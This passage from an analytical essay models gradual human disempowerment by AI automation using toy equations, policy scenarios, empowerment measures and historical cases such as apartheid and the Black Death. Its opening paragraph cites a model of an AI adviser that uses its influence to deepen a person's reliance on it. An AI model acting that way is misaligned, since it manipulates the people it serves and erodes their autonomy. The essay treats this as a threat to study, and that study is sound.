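A similar loop can affect one person. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person whose reliance on an AI adviser grows with use and fades with disuse. An adviser that uses its current influence to increase that reliance gains more influence later. The paper describes its equation as a deliberate caricature, and it leaves out people who use the advice to make a different plan of their own.

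The essay's most useful idea for a modeler is the critical threshold, a point after which the actor can no longer bring the threat under control. It argues that this point usually comes well before the actor has lost everything. The model above has no such threshold, because with p = 0.5 people can slow automation but never stop it. If p is 1.5, they can stop it, and even push it back, whenever L is above two-thirds. They lose this ability at a different automated share under each definition:

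| Definition | Automated share above which people can't stop automation |
|---|---|
| Refusal, no delay | 0.18 |
| Labor | 0.33 |
| Tax | 0.60 |
| Spending | 0.67 |
| Votes | None |

Under the labor definition, an economy that starts with an automated share of 0.3 returns to human work, while one that starts at 0.4 automates completely. At the threshold between these outcomes, people still earn two-thirds of all income. The choice of definition here decides whether people still have time to act, which matters more than whether the transition takes a few years more or less.

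### When automation reverses

Suppose that the automated share has reached 0.9, and a law then returns it to 0.1 and keeps it there. With a five-year delay, organizing capacity has fallen to 0.38 by the time A first reaches 0.9. If the economy stays at 0.9 for decades before the law passes, capacity falls to about 0.10. Leverage recovers as follows:

| Years after the reversal | Labor | Refusal, immediate reversal | Refusal, late reversal |
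|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Labor leverage returns at once because its formula depends only on the current automated share. Tax and spending leverage also return at once. Organizing capacity is a stock, so people have to rebuild it. Refusal leverage eventually returns to 0.81 in both cases.

Labor leverage returns less immediately than it appears to, since employers can need workers whom nobody has trained. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) models human skill as a stock that grows when workplaces give people varied tasks to learn from and decays when they don't. A firm with few skilled workers does best by designing work around machines, which gives its workers little chance to learn, so skill stays low. A firm with many skilled workers does best by designing work around people, which keeps them skilled. Moving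 from the first situation to the second takes outside intervention, such as a large investment in education, a subsidy, or a legal minimum for how far work must be designed around people.

A simulation that uses this equation for C can produce long delays in recovery but never an irreversible loss of organizing capacity, because the equation has no hysteresis. *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (2026) uses that term for a system whose threshold for changing state differs from its threshold for changing back. For any automated share A, C has one resting value, 1 − A, and always returns to it eventually.

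A small change makes permanent loss possible. Suppose organizations with a capacity below 0.2 lose members faster than they can recruit them, whatever the automated share A. If A rises slowly, organizations shrink, then collapse once A passes 0.8. Returning A to 0.1 doesn't bring them back, because a capacity of zero is now also a stable state.

The delay gives people some extra time in this version. Capacity is still 0.38 when A first reaches 0.9, so an immediate reversal saves the organizations. If A stays at 0.9, capacity drops below 0.2 about five years later. A reversal after that restores people's work but leaves them unable to refuse together unless someone helps them start again.

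Other stocks could shorten the time to act. In Wossnig's simulation, deeper automation increases wealth inequality and makes it grow faster, which leaves less time for cheap intervention. Wossnig took some of these results from earlier versions of the simulation and presents them as illustrations of the mechanism.

Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of human influence effectively irreversible. To test that claim, a modeler needs a stock that can fail to recover, and should say which observation justifies modeling it that way. No observation justifies the figure of 0.2.

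### One policy under five definitions

Suppose the automated share is 0.5, households receive half of automated income, and the state raises the tax on that income from 10 to 30 percent. Out of 100 units of income, 50 are automated, so the state collects 10 more units, and it pays them all to households. If the tax comes out of the half that households weren't receiving, they now receive 35 of the 50 units, or 70 percent, instead of 25.

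| Definition | L before | L after |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Spending | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Tax | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Votes | 1 | 1 |
| Refusal, five-year delay | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Tax leverage falls because wages still bring in 15 units of tax while automated income now brings in 15 instead of 5. Spending leverage rises because households have 85 units to spend instead of 75. If the modeler excludes spending that the state pays for, spending leverage stays at 0.75.

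The policy also changes how fast automation spreads in the simulation. Under the tax definition, automation now takes 6.4 years to go from half of income to nine-tenths, instead of 7.4. Under the spending definition, it takes 9.0 years instead of 8.1. Two modelers who disagreed only about the definition of leverage could therefore give a minister opposite answers about whether the policy speeds up automation or slows it down.

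Neither simulation includes the tax's most direct effect, which is to make automation less profitable. A modeler could represent this by lowering g. If the tax reduced g by a fifth, the last part of the transition would take 8.0 years under the tax definition, so automation would be slower than before the policy even though leverage had fallen.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that such redistribution makes people depend more on the state just as the state needs them less. In the example, households get 10 of their 85 units from the government and could lose those 10 in one budget.

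The spending figures have a different problem, in that they don't show how income is divided among households. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that people can accumulate capital but can't have more than one brain, so income becomes more unequal by default when it moves from labor to capital. Most of the 25 units of automated income that households received before the policy could have gone to a few of them. An equal payout of 10 units might therefore change most people's position more than the rise from 0.75 to 0.85 suggests.

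*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that the state give each citizen a key to a portion of computing power, which only that citizen could activate or lease to others. The stated aim is to give citizens leverage like that of workers who can withhold their work. Suppose the keys control a fifth of automated production. At A = 0.5, people could then withhold 50 units of work and 10 of automated output, so a labor definition that included the keys would give 0.60. At A = 0.9, it would give 0.28 instead of 0.10. The keys would have to work even if the state that issued them objected, and withholding computing power would still have little effect unless people coordinated.

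### Adding social reaction

In all these simulations, leverage falls or stays constant as automation spreads. With p = 0.5, nothing people do can stop the automated share from rising. The model is therefore open to Jedlička's criticism that gradual disempowerment scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress and a society that hardly resists.

Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that could interrupt it. People who lose work or autonomy may organize against AI, as English textile workers did against machines in 1811–1812 and screenwriters did in 2023. Displaced workers are now often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organize. Countries with different laws and labor protections may also automate at different speeds, and a single A for the whole world would hide those differences.

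People may also react before automation arrives. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden social change that people bring about because they expect a technological one. A model can represent this by making resistance depend on the automated share people expect in, say, five years. The same expectation drives the anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people stop learning skills they think AI will replace. Expecting automation could therefore slow it down by increasing resistance and speed it up by discouraging people from learning those skills.

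A modeler can add social reaction to the labor version as a second brake:

dA/dt = g × A × (1 − A) × (1 − p × L − q × R)

R is the strength of the reaction, and q is its effect on automation. The simplest assumption is that people resist more as they lose more work, so R = A. This closes a balancing loop, in which automation provokes the resistance that slows it. The result depends almost entirely on q:

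| q | What happens to automation |
|---|---|
| 0 | Reaches 0.9 in 15.1 years |
| 0.5 | Reaches 0.9 in 22.0 years |
| 1.0 | Reaches 0.9 in 66 years |
| 1.5 | Stops at 0.5 |

At q = 0.5, the reaction grows exactly as fast as labor leverage shrinks, so the brake stays constant and the transition takes as long as it did with votes.

But people who have lost their work have more reason to resist and fewer means to do it. If resistance needs both, R could be A × (1 − A), which is largest when half of income is automated and falls to zero at full automation. With q = 1.5, automation then no longer stops at 0.5. It slows most when A is about a third, speeds up again, and reaches 0.9 after 25 years. Jedlička's dispute with Kulveit and colleagues, who expect AI-enhanced security forces to make effective protest harder, is largely about this difference.

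Jedlička's critique makes a strong case for including R, but it gives no way to estimate q. Jedlička acknowledges that the mechanisms aren't yet a procedure for building scenarios, that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a suppressed uprising can strengthen the existing order. Disempowerment could also last a long time before unrest interrupts it.

Evidence from actual AI projects is also limited. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) lists resistance by employees and users, along with collective action by actors and writers, among the reasons organizations abandon AI systems or never build them. This shows that the loop exists but not how strong it is across an economy. Other modelers knowingly leave the loop out. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026), for example, lists political instability that limits further automation among the effects its equations don't capture.

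Resistance has a large effect in one simulation that does include it. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding* (2026) models an agency that uses AI to review research proposals. When resistance spreads, the strain on the agency's budget holds AI deployment at about 0.06, where the model's maximum is 0.85. This result depends on reviewers' pay and AI running costs coming out of the same budget, so it may not apply to other institutions.

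### When the state can remove the brake

A government might restrict automation because it fears a revolt. The Roman emperor Vespasian is said to have rewarded an engineer for a cheap way to move heavy columns but refused to use it, so that the poor could keep earning their living. Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, retell the story and build a formal model of the choice. In their model, workers give up their wages if they revolt, and a successful revolt takes the capital owners' income. Ignoring other costs of revolting, the chance that the regime survives is

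wage ÷ reward for a successful revolt

The reward is proportional to capital income per worker. Automation beyond a certain point lowers wages and raises capital income, so it makes a revolt more likely to succeed. Individual firms ignore this risk, but a state that represents capital owners takes it into account.

Suppose an economy has twice as much labor as capital, and a unit of either can do the same amount of any task. With one standard form of the model's production function, a competitive market automates 33 percent of tasks. If there is a threat of revolt and the state can only regulate automation, the best level for capital owners is the one that maximizes wages, about 14 percent. Without that threat, capital owners would want about 68 percent, which maximizes their income but yields less total output than the market does.

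The state can also use taxes to provide public goods, which workers lose if they revolt. It then allows more automation than under regulation alone, though still less than the market would produce. It can instead pay for repression, which reduces the chance of a successful revolt to a fixed level. It then has no reason to limit automation for the sake of wages and allows at least the 68 percent.

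Acemoglu and colleagues find that repression becomes more attractive as capital accumulates. Redistribution gets more expensive as automation advances, while repression costs a constant fraction of output. Repression eventually begins if no revolt succeeds first, unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive. Growing capital can also lead its owners to support a coup against a democracy. These theoretical results follow from assumed costs, which the paper doesn't estimate from data.

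Falling wages lower leverage under the labor definition, because workers have less to withhold, but raise it here, because workers have less to lose by rebelling. The model can treat the second effect separately because in it the number of people a revolt needs doesn't depend on automation. But if machines also replace soldiers and police, as in the example of the automated capital, a revolt needs more people and the threat weakens even without extra spending on repression.

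A modeler could represent the state's choice in the small model by letting q fall once the state pays for repression. Suppose R = A and q = 1.5, so resistance has stopped automation at half of income. If repression then cuts q to 0.5, automation resumes and reaches 0.9 eleven years later.

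## Keeping several quantities or combining them

The simulations used one definition of leverage at a time, but people have jobs, savings and votes all at once. Adding these quantities together would count some leverage twice because they overlap. Wages fund most household spending and, partly through that spending, much of government revenue.

### One source behind several readings

In the earlier example, someone earns 100 dollars, pays 20 in tax and spends 80. If she stops working, her employer, the treasury and shops lose 200 dollars between them, but the economy loses only the 100 dollars of goods she would have produced. The other 100 dollars is the money that would have bought those goods, so adding the losses counts the same output twice. Each loss is still a fair measure of her leverage over that one party. A boycott also adds little to a long strike, because a striker whose savings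 have run out has no money left to withhold from shops.

The chain starts with the stocks behind labor leverage, which are trained people, installed machines and tasks not yet automated. These determine how much work employers pay people to do. Wages and the returns on household wealth fund household spending, and the state taxes both wages and spending. Refusal depends on the same chain, because organizing capacity gives people leverage only where someone needs the members' work. Only votes start outside this chain, with the electoral register and the rules for counting.

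In the small model, labor, spending and tax leverage depend only on the automated share, A. If A rises from 0.8 to 0.9, labor leverage falls from 0.20 to 0.10, spending leverage from 0.60 to 0.55 and tax leverage from 0.43 to 0.25. Because A determines all three, the three declines provide no more information than one. In a real economy, spending can differ from wages because some people live on dividends or benefits. A modeler can avoid double counting by recording each unit of income once, at its source, and calculating spending and taxes from it.

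### Average, geometric mean and minimum

At an automated share of 0.9, the small model gives 0.10 for labor, 0.55 for spending, 0.25 for tax and 1 for votes. Its versions of refusal range from 0.01 to 0.09, so this example uses 0.05. The average of the five values is 0.39, their geometric mean (the fifth root of their product) is 0.23, and the minimum is 0.05.

These results differ because each method makes a different assumption about whether one kind of leverage can replace another. The production function used earlier for people and machines can express this as an elasticity of substitution:

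| How easily one kind replaces another | Combined leverage at A = 0.9 | Combined leverage at A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly (average) | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Elasticity of 2 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Elasticity of 1 (geometric mean) | 0.23 | 0 |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Not at all (minimum) | 0.05 | 0 |

In an average, a gain of 0.1 in any reading offsets a loss of 0.1 in another. This is plausible when two kinds of leverage hurt the same party in the same way. A company that loses 5 million dollars of profit may not care whether a strike or a boycott caused it. Offsetting is less plausible across the whole list. At full automation the average is still 0.30, entirely because of votes and the assumption that households receive half of automated income.

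With a geometric mean, doubling one reading makes up for halving another, but a single zero makes the whole result zero. This suits kinds of leverage that multiply each other's effect. For example, a vote has no effect if nobody carries out the decision, however large the majority. But retired people have no work to withhold, so their geometric mean would be zero, even though they can vote a government out.

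Using the minimum makes sense when people need every kind of leverage in turn, but few decisions need all five. If voters must pass a reform, taxpayers must fund it and officials must carry it out, the weakest step limits how far the reform can go.

The choice also affects which policies look worthwhile. Doubling refusal from 0.05 to 0.10 raises the average only from 0.39 to 0.40, but it raises the geometric mean from 0.23 to 0.27 and doubles the minimum. The average also depends on how the readings are grouped. If a modeler first merges labor, spending and tax into one economic reading of 0.30, the average rises to 0.45, because votes count for a third of it instead of a fifth.

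Statisticians who rank countries have to decide how to combine several quantities, because a ranking needs a single score. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* gives technical guidelines for doing this. A simulation doesn't need a single score, so it can keep the quantities separate.

### Separate stocks joined by conversions

If the quantities stay separate, the model needs rules for how one kind of leverage produces another. People can turn money into political influence by lobbying, votes into income by electing a government that redistributes, and organization into votes by persuading union members to vote. Lobbying uses up money, so the model must subtract the cost from household wealth, but a union keeps its members after they vote, so the model shouldn't reduce its membership.

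The same conversion can help people at first and later work against them. Suppose households receive 60 of an economy's 100 units of income and the owners of AI firms receive 40. Each side spends 1 percent of its income on lobbying over a tax on automated income, and the chance that the tax passes equals the households' share of all lobbying money, which is 60 percent. If automation changes the incomes to 15 and 85, the chance falls to 15 percent under the same rule. Without the tax, households may fall further behind and have less to spend on the next campaign, which closes a reinforcing loop.

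Kulveit and colleagues call this mutual reinforcement. They argue that the links between economies, states and cultures don't favor human interests as such, so whoever has power in one system can use it to gain power in another. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both government policy and public attitudes. Kulveit and colleagues also warn of shifted burdens, where people use one system to correct another and become more dependent on the first. These are some of the conversions that could run against people:

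| Conversion | How people could use it | How it could run against them |
|---|---|---|
| Money into political influence | Households fund campaigns | AI firms fund larger ones |
| Votes into redistribution | Voters tax automated income | The state gains leverage over the people it pays |
| Political power into control of information | The state limits manipulative AI content | The state decides what citizens can learn |
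| Organization into votes | Unions bring out their members | Companies organize voters against restrictions on AI |

Kulveit and colleagues discuss three of the four rows, and the row on organization extends their argument. They also say that giving individuals more power over the state isn't a complete answer, because it would expose the state more to harmful changes in culture.

Their examples show that such conversions exist but not how strong they are. If the links are neutral, they could also spread gains, as when voters use a government they control to protect workers. The pessimistic conclusion depends on their further claim that firms, states and individuals all have their own reasons to adopt AI, so every system moves in the same direction. A modeler can test how much this claim matters by letting automation reduce people's leverage only in the economy and seeing whether voters repair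 the damage.

The drawback of separate stocks is that the modeler must estimate a rate for each conversion between them. Five kinds of leverage allow 20 one-way conversions. It would be sensible to begin with the few that have an obvious mechanism and set the rates for the rest to zero.

### Influence in bits

Another approach is to look for a single measure that covers every kind of action. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed one for animals and robots in *Empowerment*. An agent's empowerment is the largest amount of information that its actions can transmit to its later sensor readings, which engineers call channel capacity. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Strikes, purchases and votes would all be actions in one calculation, so the measure would not count the same influence twice.

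Suppose a town votes on whether to keep its hospital. The government follows the vote 90 percent of the time and otherwise does the opposite. Empowerment is the highest possible average of

log₂(chance of the result after this vote ÷ overall chance of the result)

To find the highest value, the modeler varies how often the town votes each way. Here the average is highest when the town votes each way half the time, which gives both results an overall chance of 0.5:

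0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5) = 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits

The even split only serves to find the maximum and doesn't predict how the town will vote. *Empowerment* (2013), a later introduction, explains that the measure concerns potential influence, whether or not the agent uses it, so it suits leverage well.

Bits don't measure whether people can get what they want. The town would have a full bit whether the government always obeyed the vote or always did the opposite. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives a more troubling example. In one version, a robot lets a person flip one of seven switches, or none, at each of three steps. That allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits, but the switches do nothing the person wants. In the other version, the person can achieve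 any of four goals but can't use the switches, which gives only 3.7 bits. By this measure, people who could choose among 512 breakfast cereals but had no say over any law would have 9 bits of empowerment.

### Counting goals and adding up people

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, include goals in their measure, which they designed as an objective for AI systems. For each goal a person might have, they estimate the chance that the person would achieve it if they tried. With the exponent they suggest, 2, the formula is

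power = log₂(sum of the squared chances)

Someone who can achieve either of two goals for certain has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. The table compares this with empowerment and with Dahl's measure, the difference that the vote makes to the probability of a result:

| What the government does | Dahl's measure | Empowerment | Heitzig and Potham's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the vote | 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
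| Follows it 90% of the time | 0.8 | 0.53 bits | 0.70 bits |
| Follows it 70% of the time | 0.4 | 0.12 bits | −0.03 bits |
| Ignores it and keeps the hospital | 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Ignores it and tosses a coin | 0 | 0 bits | −1 bit |

A town that gets its way 70 percent of the time has slightly less power on this measure than a town whose government always keeps the hospital regardless of the vote. A measure of leverage should rank the first town higher. The ranking is reversed because Heitzig and Potham square the chances, which they do to give an AI system a reason to reduce uncertainty. Without the squares, the first town would have 0.49 bits and the second would have 0.

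To combine people, Heitzig and Potham convert each person's bits back into an effective number of options, which is 2 for one bit and 4 for two. Leaving out an exponent that affects comparisons over time, the total for a population is

−(1 ÷ first person's options + 1 ÷ second person's options + …)

If two people have two options each, the total is −(0.5 + 0.5) = −1. If one of them is left with a single option while the other now has a million, the total worsens to −1.000001, even though the average number of bits rises from 1 to about 10. The formula therefore protects what Heitzig and Potham call a person's last binary choice.

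This protection weakens as the population grows. With three people who have two options each, the total is −1.5. Leaving one person with a single option while giving the other two a million each improves it to about −1. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, prove that a higher exponent on each person's options preserves the protection in larger populations. In a country of 50 million, their formula requires an exponent of about 26 to protect one citizen's last choice against gains by everyone else. At that value, the total depends almost entirely on the least powerful people, much as the minimum does. They acknowledge that such strong aversion to inequality might seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

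### Why nobody can calculate this for a society

A sum over individuals misses what people can do only as a group. When a million people vote at random, each voter's 0.0008 chance of being decisive amounts to less than a millionth of a bit. These amounts add up to 0.46 bits, but the voters together control a full bit. Heitzig and Potham suggest in a footnote measuring the collective power of every group instead, but this quickly becomes impractical because even 40 people can form more than a trillion groups.

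People also affect one another's power. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the single-agent definition of empowerment doesn't extend directly to several interacting agents. Heitzig and Potham leave people's influence on each other's power to future research. In very large settings, they expect disputes over who counts as human.

The calculation is hard even for one agent. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the standard method as needing too much computation for a robot to use while it operates, and proposes a faster one. For a society, the modeler would need the probability of every later situation after every possible sequence of actions. The result would also depend on how finely the model describes those situations, because a model that distinguishes more products gives consumers more bits. Heitzig and Potham tested their own measure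 in a small grid with one simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way, though it had no information about where the person wanted to go.

A modeler could still use bits for a single service that keeps records. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose comparing how often people achieve the goal they pursued with how often they would achieve it by chance. This gives a lower limit on how much the results reveal about what people wanted. Suppose people come to a benefits office with one of ten possible requests, and its decisions satisfy two of the ten on average, whether or not the person asked for them. The chance rate is then 20 percent. If people get what they asked for 60 percent of the time, the lower limit is

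0.6 × log₂(0.6 ÷ 0.2) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4 ÷ 0.8) = 0.55 bits

The number of bits falls to zero if their success rate drops to 20 percent, but rises again to 0.32 if they never get what they asked for, because the decisions then reveal what they didn't want. Anyone monitoring the office would need to track both rates as well as the number of bits.

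## Checking the definitions against cases where they disagree

A modeler can use a historical case to test definitions of leverage only if they predict different outcomes for it. Most countries are little help. In a rich democracy where most adults work, pay taxes, vote and can join a union, all five definitions predict that the government will look after its people, so if it does, the modeler can't tell which definition is right.

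The outcome also needs its own measurement, so large pensions can't be both the evidence of pensioners' leverage and its result. It also helps to write down the predictions before looking at what happened:

| People | Outcome | Labor | Spending | Tax | Votes | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensioners in rich democracies | Public pensions | Small | Small | Small | Large | Small |
| Black South Africans under apartheid | The right to vote | Won early | Won late, if ever | Unclear | Never won | Won once workers organize |
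| European peasants after the Black Death | Freedom from serfdom | Gained everywhere | Unclear | Unclear | No change | Gained where peasants can resist together |
| Citizens of Gulf oil states | Public benefits, and a say in government | Little of either | Little of either | Little of either | Little of either | Unclear |

The spending column leaves out whatever people buy with money from the state.

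### Pensioners in rich democracies

In OECD countries, 25.7 percent of people aged 65 to 69 have a job, compared with 82.5 percent of those aged 25 to 54. Yet the average income of people over 65 is 87 percent of the population average, according to the OECD's *Recent pension reforms*. The OECD's *Long-term projections of public pension expenditure* puts public pensions at 8.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 and projects 10.0 percent in 2050. The OECD's *Old-age pensions*, using a slightly different measure, puts them at about a fifth of government spending.

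Only the votes definition predicted this. *Aging Advanced Capitalist Democracies*, which covers 21 countries since the 1960s, supports that definition. It finds that older voters push governments to protect pension budgets at the expense of investment.

But dictatorships pay pensions too. Theories based on voting predict that democracies spend more on pensions, because the old form a majority with the middle-aged or the poor and outvote everyone else. Theories based on efficiency predict that similar countries spend similar amounts whether or not they hold elections, because pensions insure people against risks or replace care that families used to provide. Using data from 1960 to 1990, *Social Security and Democracy* (Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin, 2002) found little difference in pension spending between democracies and dictatorships with similar economies and populations. If anything,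 the democracies spent slightly less of their GDP.

Large pensions are therefore weak evidence that votes produce them. Votes may still protect pensions in democracies, since a dictatorship could spend as much on them for another reason, such as keeping its workers loyal.

Having more elderly voters doesn't necessarily mean each gets more money, either. The OECD expects the number of people aged 65 and over per 100 people aged 20 to 64 to rise from 33 in 2025 to 52 in 2050, a 58 percent increase. Pension spending as a share of GDP would rise by only 14 percent. Pension spending per older person would fall by roughly 28 percent relative to output per working-age person, partly because governments have already passed laws that delay retirement and lower benefits for future pensioners.

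Pension spending is also an imperfect measure of what pensioners want. The Political Quarterly reports that four in ten British pensioners want more spending on education, while only three in ten want more on pensions.

### Black workers under apartheid

South Africa's apartheid governments denied the Black majority the vote for more than four decades, while farms, mines and factories depended on Black labor. Elisabeth Wood's *Forging Democracy from Below* describes how the state kept that labor cheap. Black people needed a pass to live in a city, and the authorities could revoke the pass of a worker fired for union activity. The labor definition assigns these workers high leverage throughout this period, so it can't explain why they waited so long for political rights.

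On 9 January 1973, workers at a brick factory outside Durban went on strike, although Black workers had no legal right to strike. By the end of March, close to 100,000 people had joined them, about half of the African workers employed in the city, according to South African History Online's *1973 Durban strikes*. *The 1973 Durban strikes* by G. Wood (1992) gives a lower count of more than 60,000 and adds that the strikes surprised most people. A modeler using Granovetter's thresholds would expect such surprises.

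*The rise and fall of COSATU's 'one industry, one union' aspiration*, by Godfrey, Jacobs and Macun, says the new unions that followed grew slowly at first and then faster, helped by good organization, gains for their members and opposition to apartheid. The Congress of South African Trade Unions (COSATU) brought many of them together in 1985 with about 400,000 members, and had about 1.2 million by 1990. The government opened negotiations that year, and the first election open to all adults took place in 1994.

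This sequence fits the refusal definition best. Employers had needed Black workers for generations, but in the two decades before the settlement the workers became better able to stop work together.

The spending definition does poorly. *'We do not think that the Bantu is ready for labour unions'* (2017) describes manufacturers whose home market stayed small because they paid Black workers so little. Industry as a whole could have gained from better-paid customers, but this gave workers no leverage over their own employers, much as in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model.

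Scholars disagree about how much labor pressure contributed to the settlement. Elisabeth Wood argues that strikes, protests and the cost of suppressing them eventually convinced business owners that compromise would serve them better, and that the owners then pressed the government to negotiate. Foreign sanctions added to the cost, but she traces their tightening to the government's crackdown on the protests, so the sanctions were partly a result of popular pressure.

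Levy, in *Sanctions on South Africa*, thinks sanctions probably had a very small role in ending apartheid, because they did limited economic damage and the political change came long after they began. He instead credits the collapse of the communist bloc. As the international relations blog Duck of Minerva summarizes the argument, the government had less to fear from a transition once communism had ended. The free-market institute AIER instead emphasizes apartheid's inefficiency, including its restrictions on markets in land and labor.

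These explanations can all be partly right. Suppose the government values continued white rule at 60 and a settlement at 30. Strikes, protests and inefficiency lower the first value to 45, which is still above 30. The end of the Soviet threat then raises the value of a settlement to 50, so the government settles. Neither change would have produced a settlement alone, so we can't use the historical record to divide the credit between them. A modeler who attributes the whole result to the unions will overestimate the effect of refusal.

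### Peasants after the Black Death

The plague of 1346–1353 killed over half the people of Europe and the Middle East, according to *Labor Markets After the Black Death* (Peters, 2010). Labor became scarce. Serfdom, which bound peasants to a lord's land, ended in western Europe but became harsher in much of the east. If scarcity were enough for leverage, peasants should have become freer everywhere. Course notes from the University of Toronto date the eastern "second serfdom" from the late fifteenth or sixteenth century to the eighteenth, and place it east of the river Elbe, in countries including Prussia, Poland, Russia and Hungary.

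Scarcity can raise the wages free laborers demand, but it also gives landowners a stronger reason to use force. Suppose a serf costs a lord 10 units a year in upkeep and another 5 to prevent escape. Before the plague, free laborers would work for 12, so the lord saved money by hiring them. After the plague, they could demand 20, so a serf at 15 became cheaper. But if peasants resisted together and raised the cost of control from 5 to 12, a serf would cost 22 and the lord would be better off paying the free wage.

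In *Agrarian class structure and economic development in pre-industrial Europe* (1976), the historian Robert Brenner made the balance of force between lords and peasants central, arguing against historians who explained economic change mainly by population or trade. Trade in particular seems to have had opposite effects in east and west. In his account, which the encyclopedia article *Brenner debate* summarizes, eastern lords enserfed their peasants to grow grain for western buyers. Brenner thought western peasants could resist because they were better organized, and he considered the contrast between Germany west and east of the Elbe the clearest example.

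Understanding Society's *The Brenner debate revisited* (2010) recounts the responses to Brenner from leading economic historians, including M. M. Postan and Emmanuel Le Roy Ladurie. Heide Wunder devoted her reply, *Peasant Organization and Class Conflict in Eastern and Western Germany*, to the German comparison. In a later article, Brenner compared relations within each class as well as between classes. Lords had to cooperate too, because a lord short of workers could gain by offering a neighbor's peasants better terms. Peters attributes eastern serfdom to landlords who colluded. A model therefore needs to include employers' capacity to organize as well as workers'.

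The University of Toronto notes describe western serfdom as already eroding before the plague, partly because a growing population supplied landless laborers who would work for low wages, so landowners didn't need to bind anyone. Eastern serfdom tightened a century or more after the plague. The Black Death is good evidence that labor scarcity doesn't guarantee freedom, but because of these dates it is weaker evidence about what decided the outcome in each region.

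### Citizens of Gulf oil states

Foreigners do most of the private sector's work in the Arab monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC). In 2024 they made up 99.4 percent of private-sector workers in Qatar, 95.8 percent in Kuwait and 79.7 percent in Saudi Arabia, according to *GCC*, a table from GLMM, a research program on Gulf migration. Citizens pay little tax on their earnings. The draft law on personal income tax that Oman's parliament took up was the first in any GCC country, according to AGSIW's *The bread and butter issues of jobs and taxes in the Gulf*.

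The labor, tax and spending definitions therefore predict that these governments would neglect their citizens. But the IMF (2015) credits these countries with decades of substantial improvement in living standards. Much of the money reaches citizens as government pay. The IMF describes a high public wage bill, and *Labor Market Dynamics in Oman* (Tabti and Troug, 2025) recommends narrowing the gap between public and private wages. Some of this pay is for work the state needs, and some resembles a transfer, but a budget records all of it as wages.

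Most of the definitions look right if the modeler measures the outcome by citizens' control over government decisions, which is limited under hereditary rulers, but wrong if the measure is living standards. A ruler might share oil money out of generosity or because he fears unrest. If he fears unrest, citizens have some leverage through refusal, which would not show up in counts of taxes or private-sector jobs.

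Foreign workers in Qatar are the harder case for the labor definition. Most private business would stop if they all left, but they can't vote there, and an employer who loses one worker can usually recruit another from abroad. Mohseni's result about identical groups applies to them because the economy depends on the whole workforce, while each worker competes with many others.

Oman may provide a better test of the tax definition in future. If the state comes to rely on taxing its citizens, they should gain more say over how it spends the money. The statistical evidence on oil and democracy is too disputed for a confident prediction.

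### Scarcity without organization

The small model's labor formula, L = 1 − A, gives a serf and a free worker the same leverage. With an automated share of 0.1, both have 0.90. The refusal formula, L = C × (1 − A), gives serfs with an organizing capacity of 0.1 a leverage of only 0.09, which is much more plausible for the sixteenth-century east and for South Africa before 1973.

Organizing capacity should not multiply every effect of scarcity. After a plague, an unorganized peasant can earn more by moving to another lord, provided the lords compete and nobody can force her to stay. Scarcity then raises wages without giving peasants any say over the law. A modeler could let scarcity affect wages directly, but affect political decisions only through organization or votes.

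### Votes without economic weight

In South Africa, the vote gave new voters only limited power over the economy. In Elisabeth Wood's account, the settlement gave the Black majority political rights in exchange for constitutional protection of the existing distribution of wealth. In *South African Trade Unions*, Barchiesi (2002) reviews a collection whose editors credit unions with a crucial role in ending apartheid. Several chapters describe how COSATU then lost influence over economic policy, even though its ally, the African National Congress, was in government. One contributor thinks radical reform probably had better prospects in the 1980s, when unions could exploit the conflict between the apartheid state and foreign capital.

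Barchiesi also objects that the collection treats formal unions as the whole labor movement, leaving out casual workers and the unemployed. If he is right, membership figures understate how many people could refuse together, and may exclude the most radical of them.

But most South African voters still had work that someone needed. Pensioners come closer to having only their votes, but their situation is unusually favorable because the workers who fund their pensions expect to grow old themselves. After full automation, most voters would need support from the owners of machines, who would not have that reason to sympathize. The success of pensioners today therefore shows that some people can keep a program without working for it, but not that a whole population could.

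### The need for people never ended

In all four cases, the state or the employers still needed people. Workers pay for pensions, and officials administer them. Eastern lords forced peasants into serfdom to get their labor. Gulf states replaced their citizens in the private sector with other people, and citizens still fill many government posts. Elisabeth Wood argues that compromise was possible in South Africa because the two sides depended on each other economically. Once strikes, boycotts and sanctions ended, owners and workers could share the income they produced together. If machines had already been doing the work, owners would have had much less to gain from a settlement.

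History therefore can't show what happens when the need for people ends, so a model may reproduce all four cases and still be wrong about full automation. A modeler could mark the point in each simulation where the state no longer needs human soldiers, officials or producers, and present everything after it as extrapolation.

### How to judge someone else's model

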